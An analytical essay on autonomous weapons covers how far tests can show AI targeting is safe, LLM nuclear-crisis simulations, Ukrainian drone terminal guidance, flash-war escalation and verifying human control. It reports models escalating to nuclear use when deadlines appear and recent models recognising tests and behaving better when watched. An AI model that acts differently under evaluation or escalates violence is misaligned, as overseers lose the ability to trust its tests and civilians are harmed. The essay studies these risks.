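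A model can also behave consistently until the situation changes. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly passive and used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it used them every time. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three.

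Gemini 3 Flash made the same mistake inside one of the games. After GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

Li and colleagues found a similar break when they removed information from their scenarios. On their 0-to-1 scale for the quality of decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with a fifth of it missing and 0.74 with two-fifths missing. With three-fifths missing, the score fell to 0.52, a sharper drop than one would predict from the earlier scores. The same model also scored lower in cities, where most of the civilians are, than in open country (0.80 compared with 0.94).

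Findings from one generation of models may not hold for the next. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models behaved most aggressively when playing the United States. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models on average chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States and most often when advising North Korea. The studies measured different things, so both may be right. But an army that had approved a model based on the older result would have had little idea how its replacement would behave.

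### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often detect when someone is testing them, and they may behave better when they do. This weakens the evidence from any test, however large. If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure but detected that 900 of them were tests, only the other 100 clearly show what it would do in real use. The 3/n bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. In practice nobody knows exactly which trials the model detected as tests, because its output may not show this.

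Removing names from a test scenario may not prevent a model from recognizing the conflict behind it. Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries and places in their scenarios, yet all three commercial models refused those based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because they had identified it from other details. A model that can do this might also have memorized how the battle ended, in which case the test partly measures recall of history. The researchers screened for memorization, but their more rigorous check required data that only the open models provide.

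A model that has seen thousands of simulated strikes in training and testing could also make the opposite mistake, treating a real strike as another exercise and taking risks it would otherwise avoid. Testers can reduce both problems by replaying real sensor data through the same software the army uses in the field. A simple image detector inside a munition has neither problem, because it does not infer why it is receiving the images.

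### What the optimists get right

People who expect AI to prove able to operate without supervision have good arguments. Models have improved so quickly that a study can be out of date when it appears, and a failure found this year may be gone in the next version. Stein and colleagues used machine-generated images to recover much of the performance their detector had lost to camouflage. An argument for supervision that rests only on past models' errors will probably get weaker.

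The optimists are also right that human error is the proper comparison. Nobody requires soldiers to prove that they attack the wrong target less than once in 10,000 times. Showing that software beats people who make frequent mistakes also takes much less testing than showing that it is nearly perfect. If crews choose wrongly in 5 per cent of cases and software in 2 per cent, a trial with about 600 cases for each would detect the difference four times out of five, and an army could run it in a few weeks.

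Such a trial would justify replacing a crew that works without software. To justify removing a supervisor, an army has to know what difference the supervisor makes when the software is already in use, and the most direct evidence is the record of vetoes. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, and the supervisor stops 8 of the wrong ones and 30 sound ones. Removing the supervisor would add 8 wrongful attacks and 30 sound ones. With such figures, an army could at least see what it would gain and lose. Keeping supervisors for the sake of accuracy would be hard to defend if they stopped none of the wrong attacks.

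Driverless cars show that a large record can support a strong claim. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning as the 3/n rule to calculate that a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

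Companies instead gathered much of the evidence after release. By January 2025, cars run by the American company Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The distance was too short to settle the death rate, since human drivers would have caused fewer than one death on average over those miles, but injuries are common enough to compare. The fleet has driven much further since. Waymo began in a few districts with safety drivers on board, and removed the drivers as the record grew.

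### Why a war record is harder to build

Waymo's cars drive the same streets every day, so their past performance is a good guide to their future performance. Armies fight rarely, and each war brings different terrain, weapons and civilians. Even if a munition had an excellent record in a desert, at least some of its reliability would have to be shown again in a northern city. Most other drivers also want to avoid a crash, but an enemy wants the weapon to fail and has more reason to study it if it has a good record.

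An agreed account of what happened is the hardest thing to reproduce. After a crash there are police reports, insurance claims and witnesses, and both sides usually accept that there was a crash. After a strike, the site is often in enemy territory. The army that fired may see only a burning vehicle from above, and each side has reasons to misdescribe who was in it. Despite worldwide attention, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school almost nine months after the strike.

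Errors that nobody discovers make a weapon look safer than it is. If investigators would find only a share d of the wrongful attacks, a record of n attacks with no known error supports a bound of

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With 300 attacks and a one in five chance of discovering each error, the bound is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that chance, and it may be very low for isolated strikes on ordinary vehicles. An army would have to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that looked successful, before it could use the combat record in this way.

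A military could also copy Waymo's gradual approach by running the software without letting it fire, while people make the decisions. The software would record what it would have attacked, and nobody would die from its mistakes. This would produce many cases in real conditions, with real camouflage and civilians, and would largely avoid the problem of models that recognise a test. But when the software picks a truck that the crew leaves alone, somebody still has to find out whether it was a rocket launcher. The enemy would also have little reason to deceive software that never fires, so the record would not include the tricks the enemy would use once the software could fire.

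Testing can show the most about weapons with narrow tasks in simple surroundings. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea faces a limited range of speeds, angles and radar signals. A navy can fire drones at it in most of the combinations that matter and see immediately whether it hit the right thing. The results might justify removing the sailor who supervises the gun, as long as the ship stays away from airliners and from friendly ships that release decoys. A munition that searches a city for trucks faces far more combinations than such tests could cover. The evidence to justify removing its supervisor does not exist at present. Even with a more capable model, that evidence would require years of honest records from places like the one where the munition will be used.

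## Whether combat leaves time for human control

An army might concede that nobody has shown its weapons to be safe without a supervisor, but argue that it has to remove the supervisor anyway, because an army that waits for a person's approval will lose to enemy machines that attack within seconds. How far this is true depends on what delays the approval, and the cause differs between a ship under missile attack, a drone that has lost its radio link and a swarm searching a district.

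### Missile defence

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. A ship's radar can first see it at roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves, this gives about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in a minute and a half, and a supersonic one at 900 metres a second in about 30 seconds. If a sailor needs ten seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, there is time to deal with nine slow missiles or three fast ones. Against a volley of eight fast ones, a ship that insisted on approval would probably be hit.

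Tank crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in under a second, before the crew could even veto a shot at it, so Israel's Trophy system detects the grenade and shoots at it automatically.

Missiles approach a ship too fast for a person to approve each shot, but the captain still decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can restrict it to objects that fly too fast and too low to be airliners. The intended targets are uncrewed, but automatic defenses can still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

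### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

In Ukraine, the radio link is usually a bigger problem than lack of time. Pilots steer small attack drones by live video. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, describes portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Even when the link works, the delay can be two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

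Terminal guidance lets software fly the last stretch. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code that unlocks the targeting function, and flies towards the target area.
2. If the drone meets jamming on the way, a cruise control holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot searches the video for a target and confirms it by eye.
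4. The pilot switches on the lock, and the software steers the drone into the selected point.
5. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the aim. If not, the drone carries on alone.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves.

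These systems follow a target that a person chose, but that person's information goes out of date. Drones in combat lock on from about a kilometre away on average, which leaves 36 seconds before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. If a family car pulls up beside a targeted truck in that time and the link is down, nobody can call off the attack. The same is true of many older missiles.

Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. This keeps the pilot in control to the end. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not replace terminal guidance everywhere. But it shows that jamming doesn't force an army to let the drone choose its target.

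### How much the guidance helps

CSIS reports that guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that an attack takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Several interviewees from military units and companies agreed on these figures. These interviewees use or sell the systems, and none of the figures comes from a controlled trial.

The gain depends heavily on the starting point. Skilled pilots told CSIS that they hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range in 2024 for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rate of 70–80 per cent is 1.4 to 2.7 times that baseline, compared with 3.5 to 8 times the lower one. The Fourth Law claims in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones* that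 its module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 per cent to the cost.

Counting hits is difficult too. A software maker that had sold more than 15,000 units told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that it could not always confirm strikes visually because of jamming around valuable targets, though it was sure of hits on three tanks. Soldiers' accounts still consistently suggest that the guidance helps drones hit their targets. A pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank, and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

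None of these numbers measures how often a drone hits the wrong target. A drone that reaches the vehicle its pilot picked counts as a success even if the pilot mistook a civilian truck for a military one.

### What had reached the front by late 2026

Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It is unclear whether the army reached that share, but terminal guidance had become routine equipment by 2026.

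Drones that choose their own targets were much rarer. In June 2026 the drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, attacking any target they found in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The test had taken place two years earlier, and PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that Kokhanovskyi's present company was not involved, so the story rests on his account alone.

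The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drone was one of a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers with unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object to attack. The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where the software was to pick out an object such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a nearby building and hit neither the station nor a tank.

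Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in this account, though reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. If the account is right, a person chose the station and software chose the aim point, which is less independence than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. The strike is also a poor example of combat moving too fast for human control, because a petrol station does not move. Removing the radio made the drone immune to jamming, but it also meant that nobody could see who was standing at the pumps.

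| System | Who picks the target | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module | The pilot; software follows it | Widespread |
| Autonomous version of the Molniya | An operator picks the site, software the object | Russian attacks on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |
| Swift Beat's Bumblebee | Software can pick out and lock a target, with or without a pilot | In service with Ukraine's Khartiia unit; how often it flies without a pilot is unclear |
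| "Terminator" quadcopters | Software, anywhere in a set area | One reported test |
| Ukraine's trials in Crimea | Software | Tests, according to a former defence minister |

The description of the Bumblebee comes from LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Sources also differ on whether the Molniya is still an experiment. Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that, three days before the petrol station attack, the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" was already describing mass use of the drone.

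### Swarms and wide searches

Suppose 100 munitions search a district, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. Together they would send ten requests for approval a minute. One operator would have six seconds for each request, which is hardly enough time to decide, but ten operators would have a minute and thirty would have three minutes. A munition can circle while it waits. A parked launcher will usually still be there after three minutes, though one that has just fired may not be.

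In a swarm, then, human control is limited mostly by shortages of staff and radio links, which an army can reduce. It may not want to, since the attraction of a swarm is that a few people can direct many weapons. The military case for letting software choose targets is strongest when a large swarm faces heavy jamming and targets that hide quickly. An army that insisted on human approval under those conditions would lose some targets.

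That case was still mostly hypothetical in Ukraine. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in early 2025. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported on groups of drones, usually three, that automatically coordinated when each would strike a target people had set.

A commander can set tight limits however fast the combat will be, because this is done before the shooting starts. Such limits nearly determine what the ship's gun will hit, but limits tight enough to do the same for a swarm in a district full of traffic would leave it little to search. A commander who finds them too tight is objecting to the loss of targets much more than to a lack of time.

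### The flash war

Speed is also a reason to keep people involved. Paul Scharre, who helped to draft the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, warned in his book *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to one another faster than anyone can stop them. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent before it recovered most of the loss within minutes. A futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. Scharre points out that war has no referee who could call a similar pause.

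Two automated systems can escalate in response to each other even when neither is faulty. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices based on each other's. One charged 1.27 times its rival's price and the other 0.998 times. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, and a textbook on flies reached $23.7 million.

Weapons could do the same. Suppose one side answers each attack with *a* attacks and the other with *b*. After *n* rounds, an incident has grown by a factor of

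(a × b)ⁿ

If each side answers every attack with 1.2 attacks, attacks increase about 38-fold over ten rounds. If each answers with 0.9, they fall to 0.12 times their initial number, and the incident dies out. Leaders would have ten minutes before the 38-fold increase if each round lasted a minute, and ten days if each lasted a day. Speed therefore matters a great deal, but only when the replies grow. A gun that only shoots down missiles cannot add to the escalation because it sends no attack back.

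There is some evidence beyond the analogy. In a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, but this was a single game with imagined forces. The language models in Payne's nuclear simulations also escalated, but they took turns, so the results are only weak evidence about the effects of speed. The historical evidence is mostly about the value of delay. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran's leaders had days to choose a response and took the matter to the UN Security Council.

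The comparison with trading is limited because an order to sell costs nothing to send and arrives at once, while a drone takes minutes to fly and can usually strike only once. Forces far apart would therefore exchange strikes slowly. The danger looks most serious where two navies keep many armed drones within a few kilometres of each other, or in cyberattacks, which cross any distance immediately.

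An army can build a circuit breaker into its own systems, for example a cap on automatic replies that only a person can renew. This is in its own interest, since no government wants its software to start a war. Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states also agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships.

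### The argument from competition

Governments may still fear that they will lose a war if they keep humans in control of their weapons. An army that keeps human control is slower than an enemy that has removed it, and gives up an advantage over an enemy that has not. On this reasoning, each side should remove human control whatever the other does, although both might be safer if neither did.

The United States and China can each point to the other's drone programmes. The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, with the stated aim of offsetting China's numbers, but reportedly managed only hundreds by the deadline. Its Drone Dominance programme, launched in late 2025, set aside about $1 billion to buy small attack drones, with a target of hundreds of thousands by 2027. China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater drones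 through Beijing in September 2025, and that December it first flew the Jiu Tian, a large jet drone designed to release smaller drones. These programmes are for building drones in quantity and do not show that either country has decided to let drones choose targets unsupervised.

The reasoning also assumes that approval causes much of the delay. If finding a target, moving a weapon into range and striking takes 30 minutes, of which approval takes one, dropping approval saves about 3 per cent of that time. It also removes a check against the army hitting its own troops, which is a military loss as well as a moral one.

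Ukraine's experience supports the competition argument. Its outnumbered army, fighting for survival, did leave the decision to attack with human operators, but CSIS's main explanation for the lack of full autonomy was that the technology was not ready. The Fourth Law, an arms manufacturer, described terminal guidance as the first of five steps towards drones that fly, attack and return in radio silence. Within 18 months of the CSIS report, both sides were testing drones that chose targets. The company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, told LB.ua that the development can no longer be stopped. His company has an interest in that view, but the technology is clearly advancing quickly.

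### Checking that a person decides

An agreement could change these incentives if each side could check that the other was keeping to it, but compliance would be hard to verify. A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a computer and software that flies it into the target. If it also has a program that recognises vehicles, the pilot's switch may be the only thing that stops it from choosing its own targets. A software update can remove the switch overnight, and another can restore it before an inspection.

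The definition of an autonomous weapon can cause problems for a ban even before inspections begin. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that learned in ways exceeding human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a drone that its operator could switch off.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a system of logs in 2013. Each army would keep a sealed record of the sensor data and the operator's command for every attack, and give a treaty body a hash, which is a short code computed from the record. If anyone altered the record, it would no longer match the hash. After a suspicious strike, inspectors could ask for the record. A matching hash would prove that nobody had changed the record since the army submitted the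 hash, but not that the record was true to begin with, or that the operator had looked at the target before giving the command. Armies would also hesitate to hand over recordings that reveal how their sensors work.

Even if inspectors approved the code in a drone and its chip confirmed cryptographically which version it was running, a soldier could later swap the targeting module. CSIS describes one Ukrainian module as about the size of a bar of soap. Controls on the sale of parts would not help much either, since Nvidia's computers cost only a few hundred dollars and the company told reporters that it cannot track where they go after resale.

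Limits on features that outsiders can see are harder to evade. States could cap the number of large drones, their range or the time they can loiter, or require every armed drone to carry a working link to an operator. The caps would restrict weapons under human control just as much, which makes them hard for states to accept, and nobody can count small drones built in ordinary workshops. Wreckage can show that a drone had no link, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna may still have chosen its own target.

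The investigators could learn what that Molniya was looking for because Russia had not encrypted its code. Ukraine already encrypts the software in its own drones to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia does the same, investigators may be unable to read the code in the next wreck.
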